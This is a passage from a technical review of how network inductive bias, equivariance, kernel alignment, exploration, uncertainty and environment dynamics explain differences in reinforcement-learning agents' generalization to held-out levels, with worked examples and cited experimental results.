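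All these results concern supervised learning, where examples are independent and correctly labeled. None of them gives a generalization gap for an agent. An agent collects its own data, its successive observations resemble each other, and its rewards don't identify the best action. Each level also supplies many observations, so the number of examples doesn't translate into a number of training levels.

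The symmetry argument itself should still carry over, however. If two MLP agents start with matching weights, they choose actions with the same probabilities, collect matching data and make matching updates. One could test this by scrambling the cells of the BASIC room in the same way for all training and held-out levels. Apart from chance, the MLPs should score the same as before, including their 1.9 on held-out levels after training on 10,000. The ConvNets should get worse, because a diamond one step to the right would no longer be in a neighbouring cell of the input. The game's rules and its difficulty for an MLP would stay the same, so the drop in the ConvNets' scores would measure how much the original layout suited them.

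### When the built-in symmetry is wrong

A built-in rule helps only if the environment follows it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, classify the possibilities. Let f be the correct answer for each input, p(x) the probability of meeting input x, and g a transformation such as a quarter turn that the network has built in. At an input x that does occur, the network's equivariance is

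- correct if gx also occurs and f(gx) = g f(x);
- incorrect if gx also occurs but f(gx) ≠ g f(x);
- extrinsic if gx never occurs.

Suppose an agent has to walk to a goal on a square grid, and its network rotates the chosen action whenever the grid rotates. On an empty grid with the goal in any cell, this equivariance is correct, because if "right" was best before a quarter turn anticlockwise, "up" is best after it. If a hidden wall blocks the way up but not the way right, the equivariance is incorrect at that spot. If the goal is in the top right corner of every level, the rotated levels never occur, so the equivariance is extrinsic. The same network's equivariance can be correct, incorrect and extrinsic in different parts of one environment.

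Incorrect equivariance sets a floor under the error. Take a classifier that must give the same answer for x and gx. The inputs that the built-in transformations turn into one another form an orbit, and the classifier has a single answer for the whole orbit. The best it can do is pick the answer that is right most often. For a finite set of inputs, the result is

$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \sum_{\text{orbits } O} \; \min_{y} \sum_{x \in O,\; f(x) \neq y} p(x).$$

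For each orbit, this adds up the probability of the inputs that the best single answer gets wrong.

Suppose a fixed map of the 9 × 9 room makes a bomb subtract a point in 49 cells and add one in the other 32. If a classifier must ignore position completely, all 81 cells form one orbit. Even its best answer, "subtracts a point", is wrong in 32/81 of cases, or about 40%. A classifier that only has to ignore quarter turns has 20 orbits of four cells, plus the centre. If three of the four cells in an orbit agree, its best answer for that orbit is wrong in only one.

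When the answer is a number, such as an agent's estimate of future reward, the mean squared error is at least the average variance within orbits, weighted by each orbit's probability. If an orbit has four equally likely cells and a bomb is worth −1 in three of them and +1 in the fourth, the best single estimate is −0.5 and the mean squared error on that orbit is at least 0.75.

More data doesn't remove these floors, so they differ from memorization. A network that has seen only one cell from each orbit can fit its training data perfectly and fail in the other cells. With more levels, the contradictions appear in the training data, and the network's training score falls too. Agents that keep perfect training scores on thousands of varied levels must be able to get around the constraint. Most ConvNets can, because their dense layers can learn a different response for each position. The bound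 applies strictly only to networks that can't break their symmetry.

Wang and colleagues tested the theory on printed digits, using a network that gives the same answer when an image is reflected or rotated by quarter turns. An upside-down 6 looks like a 9, so the network should get at most half of the 6s and 9s right, and at most 90% of all digits. It got 92.5%, slightly above this limit, probably because a rotated 9 differs a little from a 6 in some fonts. An ordinary ConvNet got 96.6%. As predicted, the loss was mostly on 6s and 9s, where the network's accuracy was 63% and 76%, compared with 95% and 96% for the ordinary ConvNet. The two networks were about equally accurate on most other digits.

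They also trained a robot to imitate demonstrations of two tasks. One was to stack a triangle on a cube, where mirroring the scene mirrors the correct action. The other was to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right, where the correct directions stay the same when the scene is mirrored. If a fraction c of the episodes were stacking, a network built to mirror its action whenever the scene is mirrored could succeed in at most 0.5 + 0.5c of all episodes. Its measured success stayed close to that limit as c varied, while an ordinary ConvNet's success hardly changed.

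Extrinsic equivariance can help or hurt, and no general bound exists for it. In another version of the sorting task, the left and right sides of the table had different shades of grey, so a mirrored scene never occurred. The network with the mirror rule succeeded in 71.5% of trials and the ordinary ConvNet in 99.5%. The ConvNet could tell left from right directly, but the network with the mirror rule had to learn which of ten shades belonged to which side.

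An artificial task on two stacked spirals comes closest to the crossed comparison needed to test inductive bias as an explanation. Wang and colleagues compared a network constrained to ignore which of the two layers a point lay in with an MLP that had no such constraint. They mixed data for which ignoring the layer was correct with data for which it was extrinsic and harmful. As the harmful share grew, the constrained network got worse and the MLP got better. The networks and training procedure stayed the same, and only the fit between the data and the constraint changed.

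### Averaging an environment over its rotations

The classification so far covers single answers, but an agent's decisions also affect what happens later in the episode. Chang and colleagues' rotation-equivariant agent did badly when hidden obstacles broke the rotational symmetry, and they worked out how such a local mismatch spreads.

They describe an environment by its rewards R(s, a) and by the probabilities P(s′|s, a) that action a leads from situation s to s′. The environment has a symmetry if turning s, a and s′ together changes neither. If the true environment N lacks the symmetry, they construct an averaged environment E that has it. For the four rotations of a grid, the averages are

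$$R_E(s,a) = \frac14 \sum_{g} R_N(gs, ga), \qquad P_E(s' \mid s,a) = \frac14 \sum_{g} P_N(gs' \mid gs, ga).$$

E stands in for what a strictly equivariant agent can learn. (The average gives all four rotations equal weight, whereas a real agent visits some of them more often than others.) Two numbers measure how far E is from N at a given situation and action:

$$\varepsilon_R = |R_N - R_E|, \qquad \varepsilon_P = \frac12 \sum_{s'} |P_N - P_E|.$$

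One obstacle is enough to see how they work. Say it blocks the move to the right from a certain cell, so that the agent stays where it is, and the other three rotated copies of this move are free. In E, each of the four moves succeeds with probability 3/4 and fails with probability 1/4. At the blocked move, the true probabilities are 0 for moving and 1 for staying, so

$$\varepsilon_P = \tfrac12\bigl(|0 - \tfrac34| + |1 - \tfrac14|\bigr) = \tfrac34.$$

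The true probabilities at each of the three free copies are 1 and 0, and ε_P is ½(¼ + ¼) = ¼. So one obstacle makes E wrong in four places, three of which have no obstacle.

An agent estimates the value of an action from its reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards. Doing this calculation once in E instead of N changes the result by at most

$$\delta = \varepsilon_R + 2\gamma V_{\max}\,\varepsilon_P, \qquad V_{\max} = \frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma},$$

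where γ is the discount factor and R_max the largest possible reward. The calculation then starts again from values that are already wrong. Discounting shrinks the old error by a factor of γ, and a new δ comes on top, so the total is at most δ(1 + γ + γ² + …). If Q* is the value of an action under the best policy, then everywhere in the environment

$$|Q^*_N - Q^*_E| \;\le\; \frac{\max \delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

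With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, V_max is 10. The blocked move has δ = 2 × 0.9 × 10 × 0.75 = 13.5, and the bound is 135. But all values lie between −10 and 10, so two of them can never differ by more than 20. The bound is therefore true but gives no information about the size of the error. At the discount of 0.99 that Chang and colleagues used in their grid, the bound is 14,850, while the largest possible difference is 200.

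No other arrangement of solid obstacles makes the bound useful. If moves are deterministic, then wherever rotated copies disagree, at least one of them has an ε_P of ½ or more. At γ = 0.9, the bound drops below 20 only if every ε_P is under about 0.11. The bound is tighter when the symmetry fails only in the rewards. An obstacle that the agent can cross for a penalty of 0.5 gives ε_R = 0.375 and a bound of 3.75, which is still more than the reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The analysis does establish how a mismatch in one cell affects decisions in cells far from it.

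Chang and colleagues used this to design an agent that applies the rotation rule only where it holds. A gate λ(s, a) mixes the two environments, with λ = 0 giving E and λ = 1 giving N. They call the mixture a partially group-invariant Markov decision process. The bound then becomes max (1 − λ)δ / (1 − γ), which is zero if the gate is 1 wherever the symmetry fails. In practice, the agent has to estimate where the symmetry fails, so it trains two networks to predict the next situation, one with the rotation rule and one without. Where their predictions differ most, it switches to an ordinary network for estimating values.

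They tested it on the 15 × 15 grid with up to 40 hidden obstacles, training for 100,000 steps with each of five seeds. On the empty grid, the gate stayed near zero and the agent matched the strictly equivariant one. As the researchers added obstacles, the gated agent's returns stayed high, unlike the strictly equivariant agent's. Methods that loosen the symmetry equally everywhere did only slightly better than an agent with no symmetry.

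The gated agent also did best when half of the obstacles could be crossed for a reward penalty, which breaks the symmetry only in the rewards. In another version with 40 obstacles, 35% of moves went in a direction the agent hadn't chosen. The strictly equivariant agent did somewhat better there because it sometimes got past an obstacle by accident.

To show how the error spreads, Chang and colleagues compared the optimal values on a grid before and after turning the goal by 90 degrees, leaving the obstacles in place. The differences were largest around the obstacles and faded with distance. The strictly equivariant agent chose poor moves in the affected areas.

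The simulated robot experiments allow a rough comparison across environments. In Swimmer, which has nearly exact left-right symmetry, the strictly equivariant agent was among those with the highest final returns. In a task with a jointed arm, where collisions and joint limits break the symmetry, its training became unstable or collapsed. This pattern fits the match explanation, although it concerns how well agents learn a task rather than how well they do on held-out levels. The tasks also differ in many ways besides symmetry, so the grid experiment, where only the obstacles changed, is better evidence.

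### Putting a number on the match

Zhang and colleagues had no formal definition of the match in 2018, but the quantities above define it in a limited sense. ε_R and ε_P measure how well an environment fits a given symmetry, and the orbit formula converts a misfit into an error rate. Using them requires specifying the symmetry first and knowing the environment in detail. Wang and colleagues regard the need for such detail as the main limitation of their bounds, which require the probability of every input. These measures also don't cover soft preferences, such as a ConvNet's tendency to learn position-independent rules before others.

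Kernel theory can describe soft preferences. A kernel K(x, x′) measures how strongly training on x changes the prediction for x′. In an extremely wide network, the architecture fixes this kernel before training and it stays constant, so the outcome of training can be calculated. *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2020) derives a formula for the error on new data and, from it, a measure of how well a network suits a task.

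They split the kernel into patterns, or eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue η. Patterns with large eigenvalues need few examples. After P examples, the learner has on average recovered a share

$$\frac{P\eta}{P\eta + \kappa}$$

of each pattern. If it fits the data exactly, κ is the number that makes all the shares add up to P.

The 81-cell room is again the illustration, and the task is now to learn what an object is worth in each cell. The unshared kernel here is 1 when two cells are the same and 0 otherwise, so learning about one cell gives no information about the others. The shared kernel is 2 for the same cell and 1 for different cells, which gives the pattern "same value everywhere" an eigenvalue 82 times as large as any other. The table shows the shares after 10 examples.

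| Kernel | "Same value everywhere" | Every other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 91% | 11% |
| Unshared | 12% | 12% |

The shared kernel is far ahead on one pattern and slightly behind on the other 80. How much this helps depends on how much of the task consists of that pattern. Canatar and colleagues measure this with the cumulative power C(ρ), the share of the target function's total power (its mean square) that lies in the first ρ patterns, in order of eigenvalue:

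$$C(\rho) = \frac{\text{power in patterns } 1 \text{ to } \rho}{\text{total power}}.$$

If an object has the same value in all cells, C(1) is 100% for the shared kernel. If its value is −1 in 49 cells and +1 in 32, the average is −17/81, so C(1) is the square of that, about 4%, and the shared kernel's advantage should almost vanish. These two cases are the two environments of the crossed test, and the prediction is made from the network and the task alone, before any training. Canatar and colleagues proved more generally that, for the same kernel and inputs and without noise, a target with higher C(ρ) at every ρ has a lower relative error for any number of examples.

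The measure also worked on real data. For a kernel that corresponds to a two-layer network, C(ρ) rose faster for telling handwritten 0s from 1s than for telling 8s from 9s. The eigenvalues were nearly the same for both tasks, but the error fell faster for 0s and 1s, close to the predicted curve. With noisy labels, more data could temporarily increase the error.

Networks of ordinary width change their kernel as they train, so the theory describes them only approximately. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021) reports that the alignment between task and kernel at the start of training still ranks tasks by how hard they are for deep networks. Training usually increases this alignment, which speeds up fitting the training labels but worsens generalization on some tasks. *Aligning Inductive Bias for Data-Efficient Generalization in State Space Models*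 (2025) applied C(ρ) to state space models, a type of network for sequences, also in a supervised setting.

The kernel approach is at an earlier stage in reinforcement learning. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026), in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, extended it to agents that learn action values from changing batches of experience. They derived an exact formula for how the value estimates of a very wide MLP evolve, tested it in a deterministic grid environment, and used it to choose which situations the agent should explore next. Turning the formula into a measure of how well a network matches its task would be harder than in supervised learning, because C(ρ) depends on both the values the agent is trying to fit and the situations it visits, and both change as the agent improves.

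Another approach is to measure how much information a learner needs, beyond the training data, to generalize on a task. *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (2023) calls this amount the task's inductive bias complexity. By this measure, environments that the agent can only partly observe require much more inductive bias than fully observable ones. *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* (2024) estimates this amount relative to a starting set of possible solutions. Recognizing photographs takes less additional bias if the starting set contains only ConvNets than if it contains neural networks in general. The difference is, in effect, how much the convolutional structure contributes to that task, which is close to what Zhang and colleagues were asking for.

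Two newer measures have similar aims but measure different things. *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) describes a method that learns from demonstrations how to recognize progress towards a goal, then scores agents on tasks they haven't seen. The score rates the trained agent rather than the fit between its network and the environment. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) measures "model-task alignment" for language models that go through reinforcement learning, using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. A high score shows that a model can already do the task to some extent, whether because of its architecture or its earlier training data.

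C(ρ) therefore remains the most promising candidate, and the 2018 mazes would be a good place to test it on agents. A level of BASIC has at most about 1,300 situations (81 positions times 16 combinations of remaining objects), so researchers can calculate the best action values exactly, without training an agent first. They could then compare C(ρ) for a wide MLP and a wide ConvNet, in ordinary mazes and in mazes where an object's value depends on its cell. They would need the full error formula, because the two networks differ in their eigenvalues as well as their patterns. If the formula predicted the ConvNet's lead on held-out levels in ordinary mazes and the loss of that lead in the others, researchers would have a measure of how well a network matches its task that they could not adjust after seeing the results.

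## Explanations that do not rest on inductive bias

Measuring the match would not settle the question if something else caused much of the difference in generalization between environments. Other proposed causes are what an agent can know about a new level, the value estimates it learns alongside its policy, the situations it visits in training, irrelevant visual details, and how the environment responds to actions. Several of the experiments behind these explanations keep the network fixed, and the main results of two of them involve no network.

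### Uncertainty about the level

An agent can learn exactly what to do on a training level, but on a new level several answers may fit everything it has learned, and it can't tell which one is correct. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) argues that this turns a fully observed task into a partly observed one. Even if the image contains the answer, the agent doesn't know how to find it there.

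Suppose an agent sees a picture and has to open either a red door or a blue one. Opening the correct door ends the episode, while opening the wrong one deducts a point and lets the agent try again. In training, the agent learns the correct door for every picture, so it never needs a second try. For a new picture, given the agent's training experience, the red door is correct with probability 0.64 and the blue one with probability 0.36.

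A policy that always opens the red door succeeds on the first try in 64% of cases. In the other 36% it keeps opening the wrong door, because the picture never changes. If episodes end after 20 tries, its expected return is 0.36 × (−20) = −7.2. A policy that tosses a coin before each try makes one mistake on average, so its expected return is about −1.

The coin is close to the best that an agent without memory can do. If it opens door y with probability π(y), and y is correct with probability p(y), the expected number of mistakes is

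$$\sum_y p(y)\left(\frac{1}{\pi(y)} - 1\right).$$

Ghosh and colleagues show that the average number of mistakes is lowest when π(y) is proportional to the square root of p(y). Here the square roots are 0.8 for the red door and 0.6 for the blue one, so an agent without memory should open the red door 4/7 of the time, which leads to 0.96 mistakes on average. An agent with memory can open the red door first and the blue one if that fails, and it makes 0.36 mistakes on average. In training it scores the same as the agent that keeps trying the same door, since the first try always works.

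Ghosh and colleagues ran a larger version with small pictures of clothing, ten possible labels and up to 20 guesses. On test pictures, a DQN agent trained on 10,000 pictures either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong label. It did better when the researchers kept its first guess and made the later ones random. An agent that tried the labels from most to least likely also did better. All three performed equally well in training. The first two used the same trained network, so the network's inductive bias can't explain why their test results differed.

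In general, let P(M | D) be the probability that the true environment is M, given the training experience D. The expected return on new levels is then

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\bigl[J_M(\pi)\bigr],$$

where J_M(π) is the policy's return in M. This equals the return in a game that draws an environment at the start of each episode and doesn't tell the agent which one. Ghosh and colleagues call this game the epistemic POMDP. POMDP stands for partially observable Markov decision process, a task in which the observations leave out something that matters. What is missing here is the agent's own knowledge.

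The best policy in this game may choose actions that are not the best in any of the possible environments. Suppose two environments are equally likely. One action earns +1 in the first and −2 in the second, another does the reverse, and waiting earns 0 in both. Each of the first two actions averages −0.5, so the agent should wait. Ordinary training optimizes the policy for the training levels, which does not favor finding this one.

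To approximate the game, Ghosh and colleagues trained four PPO agents on overlapping samples of 200 Procgen levels, with a penalty for disagreeing with the group. This method, LEEP, beat ordinary PPO on held-out levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it in Bigfish, but it does not work well in every game. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues ran LEEP on all 16 Procgen games in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023). In Starpilot, it barely learned the training levels and scored 3.2 on held-out levels, compared with 24.9 for PPO.

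Under this account, an agent's held-out return can change when only its behaviour at test time changes, which the match account gives no reason to expect. In Miner, for example, Keshari's agents beat random play on new levels only when they sampled their actions. The account also suggests why environments differ. An agent can try again after a wrong turn in a maze, but not after a mistake in a game that ends at the first one. In Fruitbot, where sampling lowered the score, the robot loses points for hitting the wrong object and can't win them back by trying again.

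However, randomness helps only in the right places. Ghosh and colleagues describe a tree of left and right choices with the goal at either the far left or the far right. The best policy without memory picks a side at random at the top and then keeps going the same way, so it reaches the goal on half its attempts. If the tree has ten levels, a policy that chooses at random at every level succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts.

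### Value estimates that need more detail than the policy

Garcin and colleagues' measurements in Procgen suggested that sharing a network with the critic pushes the actor towards recognizing levels. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) had already explained how that could happen.

They compare two levels of the game Ninja whose opening pictures show the same situation against different backgrounds. A trained agent finishes the first level in 24 steps and the second in 50. The goal is worth 10, and each step of delay multiplies the value of a future reward by 0.999. The correct predictions at the start are therefore

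$$10 \times 0.999^{24} \approx 9.76 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 10 \times 0.999^{50} \approx 9.51.$$

The best first move is to the right in both levels. But the opening picture doesn't show how long a level is, so the critic can get both predictions right only by recognizing the level, for example from its background colour. An actor that shares the critic's layers can then learn to depend on the background too.

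Giving the actor and critic separate networks is not enough, because the actor's own training signal is too sparse and noisy to train a network to process images. Raileanu and Fergus therefore built an agent, DAAC, whose actor network also predicts the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average choice. The advantage depends less on how many steps remain than the value does. A second version, IDAAC, also trains the actor's network to produce features that can't be used to tell which of two observations came earlier in an episode.

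The effect varied a lot between games. In Bigfish, PPO averaged 9.2 on the 200 training levels and 3.7 on held-out levels, while DAAC averaged 20.1 and 17.8. PPO's return fell 60% from training to held-out levels, and DAAC's fell 11%. But DAAC's training return was more than twice as high, so part of its lead came from better learning. In Maze, both agents averaged 5.5 on held-out levels, barely above the 5 that a blind agent gets. DAAC's gap was smaller only because its training return was lower, at 6.6 compared with PPO's 9.1.

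Raileanu and Fergus also tested two partial versions of DAAC in four games. One used separate networks but had the actor's network predict values instead of advantages. The other kept one shared network and added the advantage prediction. Both did worse than DAAC on held-out levels, which supports the idea that learning values in the actor's network does harm. Both also did worse on the training levels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect on generalization.

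Their evidence from varying the number of training levels is weaker. When they increased the number from 200 to 10,000, agents generalized better and predicted values less accurately. They interpreted this as a trade-off, but having more levels could separately improve generalization and make values harder to predict.

If value estimates are the problem, separating the networks should help most where similar-looking situations call for the same action but have different values. The convolutional design stays the same, so a match account that considers only shared filters predicts no change. However, Raileanu and Fergus describe the tendency to ignore the number of remaining steps as an inductive bias, and they expect it to help mainly in environments with a limited view, a goal to reach and episodes of varying length. If inductive bias includes the training objective as well as the architecture,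 their account is partly a version of the match account.

### Situations the agent did not visit

In *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023) used an agent without a neural network. The agent moves on a 5 × 5 grid and keeps a table with a number Q(s, a) for each cell s and move a, which estimates the future reward from making that move in that cell.

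In training, the agent always starts in the top left corner, and the goal is in the top right. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 2, and every other step gives −0.04, so the best return is 2 − 3 × 0.04 = 1.88. At test time, the agent starts in the bottom left corner, where the best return is 1.72. An agent that does not reach the goal within 250 steps gets −10.

The researchers compared two ways of exploring. In the first, ε-greedy, the agent makes a random move with probability ε and otherwise the move with the highest Q. In the second, UCB, it chooses

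$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \left[ Q(s,a') + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(s,a')}} \right],$$

where t is the total number of steps so far and N(s, a′) counts how often the agent has made that move in that cell. The best value of c was 45. After 10,000 steps, a move with 100 tries behind it gets a bonus of 13.7, and one with 400 tries gets 6.8. The difference is far larger than any reward, so the agent keeps returning to moves it has neglected.

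The UCB and ε-greedy agents both soon reached the best return in training. When started from a new corner, UCB reliably found the best route across 100 runs, while the ε-greedy agents did much worse and varied widely, even with the best setting, ε = 0.9. The agents stored their values in a table, whose entries share no weights, so architecture can't explain the difference. How updates spread through the table also mattered. A method that kept the ε-greedy exploration but passed rewards back along whole episodes did better than one-step updates, though still worse than UCB.

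Jiang and colleagues built an agent for Procgen called EDE, which has several output heads that estimate values separately and favours actions the heads disagree on. Its median held-out score was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the method it builds on. This supports the account less directly than the grid does, because the extra heads change the network, and better exploration can also raise scores by helping the agent learn the training levels.

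The grid example is limited because the agent could have reached the bottom left corner during training, whereas exploration cannot take an agent into a level it was never given. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) separates reachable tasks from unreachable ones. It proves, under restrictive conditions, that more varied experience helps with reachable tasks, and its experiments also show a benefit on similar unreachable ones. Changes in the network's internal representations probably explain the benefit on unreachable tasks.

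*Explore-Go* (2024) recommends training on as many reachable situations as possible when nothing is known about the test levels. Weltevrede and colleagues attribute part of the benefit on unreachable levels to representation learning. A network may represent a new situation the same way as one the agent has visited, so that what it learned about the old situation carries over. The network's inductive bias affects which situations it treats as alike.

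Agents with the same architecture can also generalize differently because of their training experience. The 2025 study *Leveraging weights signals* trained many MLP agents with PPO, each on a single MiniGrid level for two million steps. Some failed completely on unseen levels, while others generalized better. Architecture can't explain this spread, but the design doesn't separate the effect of the training level from that of the random seed.

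### Exploring at test time

Many methods for improving generalization teach agents to ignore irrelevant details such as colour. Zisselman and colleagues argue that this can't be enough in mazes. They trained an agent with memory on 128 mazes, showing it only its own position and not the walls or the goal. It solved 85% of its training mazes but did no better than a random policy on new ones. Although its observations contained almost nothing to memorize, it had apparently memorized where to move in each maze and used its early moves to work out which maze it was in.

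They then trained agents to explore, without any reward for reaching the goal. The reward at step t was

$$r_t = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{\text{near}} \rVert,$$

where s_t is a shrunken version of the current picture and s_t^near is the second most similar picture from earlier in the episode. An agent earns more by seeing new things. With 200 training levels of Maze, the exploring agents' return was only 1.7% lower on held-out levels than in training. For agents that trained to reach the goal, the drop was 38.8%. The corresponding figures were 8.5% and 27.5% in Jumper, and 4.3% and 13.1% in Miner. The size of the first Maze figure is uncertain, since another set of runs in the same paper gives 7.7% for the same exploration reward, but that is still far below 38.8%.

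Exploring alone does not solve a maze, so Zisselman and colleagues combined it with goal-seeking in a method called ExpGen. Ten goal-seeking agents each propose an action. If enough of them propose the same one (six in Maze), ExpGen takes it. Otherwise, it follows the exploring policy for a random number of steps, usually one or two, before the ten agents propose actions again.

The table shows average returns over ten runs, first on training levels and then on held-out levels. All the agents use the Impala-CNN, with a memory unit added for the exploring policy.

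| Method | Bigfish | Plunder | Maze | Heist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 8.9 / 2.9 | 9.4 / 7.8 | 9.1 / 5.6 | 6.1 / 2.4 |
| IDAAC | 21.8 / 18.5 | 24.6 / 23.3 | 6.4 / 5.6 | 4.5 / 3.5 |
| ExpGen | 7.0 / 6.0 | 5.8 / 5.5 | 9.6 / 8.3 | 9.4 / 7.4 |

IDAAC helped greatly in Bigfish and Plunder but little in Maze and Heist. ExpGen showed the opposite pattern, and in Heist, where ordinary agents do no better than chance on held-out levels, it scored well above chance. The same convolutional design can therefore fail on new levels for different reasons in different games.

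The kind of exploration also matters. In Maze, a version of ExpGen that took random actions instead of exploring when its ten agents disagreed scored 9.3 in training and 6.2 on held-out levels. ExpGen itself scored 9.6 and 8.2, so it solved about 20 percentage points more of the new mazes with nearly the same training return. Longer training doesn't seem to be an alternative, since IDAAC's held-out results in Maze and Jumper peaked after about 25 million steps of a 100-million-step run.

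Zisselman and colleagues suggest that exploring generalizes well because it doesn't depend on where the reward is. Another possible reason, on the match account, is that exploring suits small shared filters. An agent can explore a maze by following the wall on its right, a local rule that works everywhere, whereas the shortest route depends on the whole layout. Training an MLP to explore would help to decide between these explanations, because a generalization gap as small as the ConvNet's would mean that shared filters are not the reason.

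### Misleading cues in the observation

An agent can also fail on new levels because it has linked reward to a detail irrelevant to the task. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* calls this observational overfitting, meaning that the agent overfits to the observations while the underlying rules stay the same. The researchers studied it by varying the appearance of a single underlying task. In this framework, as *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes it, each observation combines useful features with decorative ones that vary from level to level.

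A small example shows how this happens. Suppose the correct action is equal to a useful feature x, and the agent also sees a decoration z. Its action is

$$a = wx + vz.$$

In the only training level, z equals 2x, so any weights with w + 2v = 1 make the agent's action, wx + vz, equal the correct action x and give a perfect training score. Gradient descent that starts from zero changes v twice as fast as w, because z is twice as large as x, and ends at w = 0.2 and v = 0.4. In a new level where z = −2x, the agent's action is 0.2x − 0.8x = −0.6x, which is in the wrong direction. If the agent trains on both levels, the only perfect solution is w = 1 and v = 0, which gives the correct action in both.

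*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* proves that, in a more general linear case, a one-step control task with a squared cost, there must be a gap between training and test performance if the policy's weights start at random and gradient descent reduces the training cost. One source of such a gap is that gradient descent leaves weights unchanged in directions that never occur in training. Part of the random starting policy therefore remains, and it affects the policy's actions when new decorations appear.

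In this account, inductive bias affects which of the perfect solutions training reaches. If the network in the example triples x before applying its weight, gradient descent reaches a solution that gives 0.38x in the new level, which is too small but now has the correct sign. Both networks can represent the same policies, and they differ only in which one training reaches. The same may be true of the two ConvNets in this study, since the larger one memorized less than the smaller one.

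The overlap is only partial because the misleading link is a property of the training levels, and changing the backgrounds can remove it without changing the network. The cue account therefore predicts that changing only the decorations, and none of the game's rules, will change the gap. A match account that considers only position-independent rules does not predict this. Misleading decorations can't explain every gap, though, since the agent in the hidden mazes saw none and still failed on new levels.

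### Training in a calmer environment

The last rival explanation concerns how an environment responds to actions. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) compared agents trained and tested in the same noisy game with agents trained in a noise-free version and tested in the noisy one. The name comes from learning tennis indoors before playing in the wind.

They built 60 variants of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout. To add noise, they changed the probability p_ij that an action leads from state i to state j to

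$$p'_{ij} = \frac{|S|\,p_{ij} + \delta_{ij}}{|S| + \sum_j \delta_{ij}},$$

where |S| is the number of states and δ_ij is a random number centred on zero. In a game with 1,000 states, a jump that was impossible before and draws δ = 0.5 now happens about once in 2,000 moves, if the other random numbers roughly cancel out.

On the hardest Pac-Man grid, agents trained without noise scored higher in the noisy game than agents trained with noise. This held at both noise levels, with two ways of exploring, and with both Q-learning and SARSA. Each result is an average over 500 agents. The effect also appeared when the researchers changed how the ghosts or the opponent's paddle moved, but only in some of the 60 variants.

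The main agents stored their values in tables, so network architecture cannot explain these results. Bono and colleagues also extended the analysis to DQN, which does use a network. They attribute the pattern to exploration. Agents trained without noise did as well as or better than agents trained with noise in the noisy game when both had explored much the same situations and actions. They did worse when their training left out situations that the other agents had visited.

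Noise may also distort the value estimates. In this version of Pac-Man, the agent loses 200 points when a ghost catches it and gains 20 for eating a food pellet. If the learning rate is 0.2, one random death after a good move lowers the estimate for that move by about 40 points. The agent then needs many ordinary games to correct it.

This evidence is only indirectly relevant to why agents with equal training scores generalize differently, because the agents trained in different environments, the study did not equalize their training returns, and the test used the same grid with different probabilities. The study shows that the dynamics of the training environment can affect transfer without any change in the learner. Its results also contrast with those from CoinRun, where random actions during training improved scores on new levels. The noise in CoinRun may have stopped a network from memorizing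 routes, which matters less when the test uses the same layout.

### What each account predicts

The table lists what should happen when researchers change one factor and hold the rest fixed. Most entries are inferences from the mechanisms, and the researchers did not state them in this form.

| Account | Architecture | More training levels | More exploration in training | Randomness at test time |
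|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | The better network depends on the environment's regularities | Gap shrinks sooner for the better-matched network | Helps if it reveals the regularity | No particular benefit |
| Uncertainty about the level | Matters through how often the first choice is correct | Less uncertainty, smaller gap | Helps only if it reduces uncertainty about new levels | Helps where the agent can try again |
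| Value estimates | Separating actor and critic helps; changing the filters matters less | Better generalization, less accurate values | Little change | Little change |
| Exploration | Effect appears even without a network | Gap shrinks as levels add new situations | Held-out return rises even if training return doesn't | Purposeful exploring beats random actions |
| Misleading cues | Matters if one network relies less on the cue | Gap shrinks once levels break the link | Helps if the same cue appears with different actions | Little change |
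| Dynamics | Effect appears even without a network | No clear prediction | Decides whether calm training is enough | Calm training may prepare an agent as well as noisy training |

Adding training levels is the least useful test for distinguishing the accounts, because nearly all of them predict that it will produce a smaller generalization gap. The improvement with more levels in the 2018 mazes therefore favours none of them. Changes to architecture and test-time behaviour are more informative, especially when combined.

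The two-door example shows how these two can combine. Suppose a better-matched network raises the chance that the first choice is correct from 0.64 to 0.99. For an agent that repeats its first choice, the expected return rises from −7.2 to −0.2, a gain of 7 points. For an agent that tries the other door after a mistake, it rises from −0.36 to −0.01, a gain of 0.35. The same improvement in the network looks 20 times as large when the agent can't recover from a mistake. A comparison of architectures across games could therefore show a crossed pattern simply because some games, or some ways of choosing actions, make recovery easier.

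The remedies can also work together. When Zisselman and colleagues replaced PPO with IDAAC for ExpGen's goal-seeking agents, they scored 18.5 in Bigfish, 7.8 in Maze and 7.2 in Heist on held-out levels. The combination kept IDAAC's result in Bigfish and most of ExpGen's gain in the other two games.

The accounts conflict more directly on why ordinary ConvNets fail in new mazes. If the main cause is a poor match between network and task, a network suited to route-finding, such as a value iteration network, should do well in Maze without exploring at test time, and adding ExpGen should help it little. If such a network still needed ExpGen as much as the Impala-CNN does, at equal training returns, a lack of built-in planning could not be the main problem.
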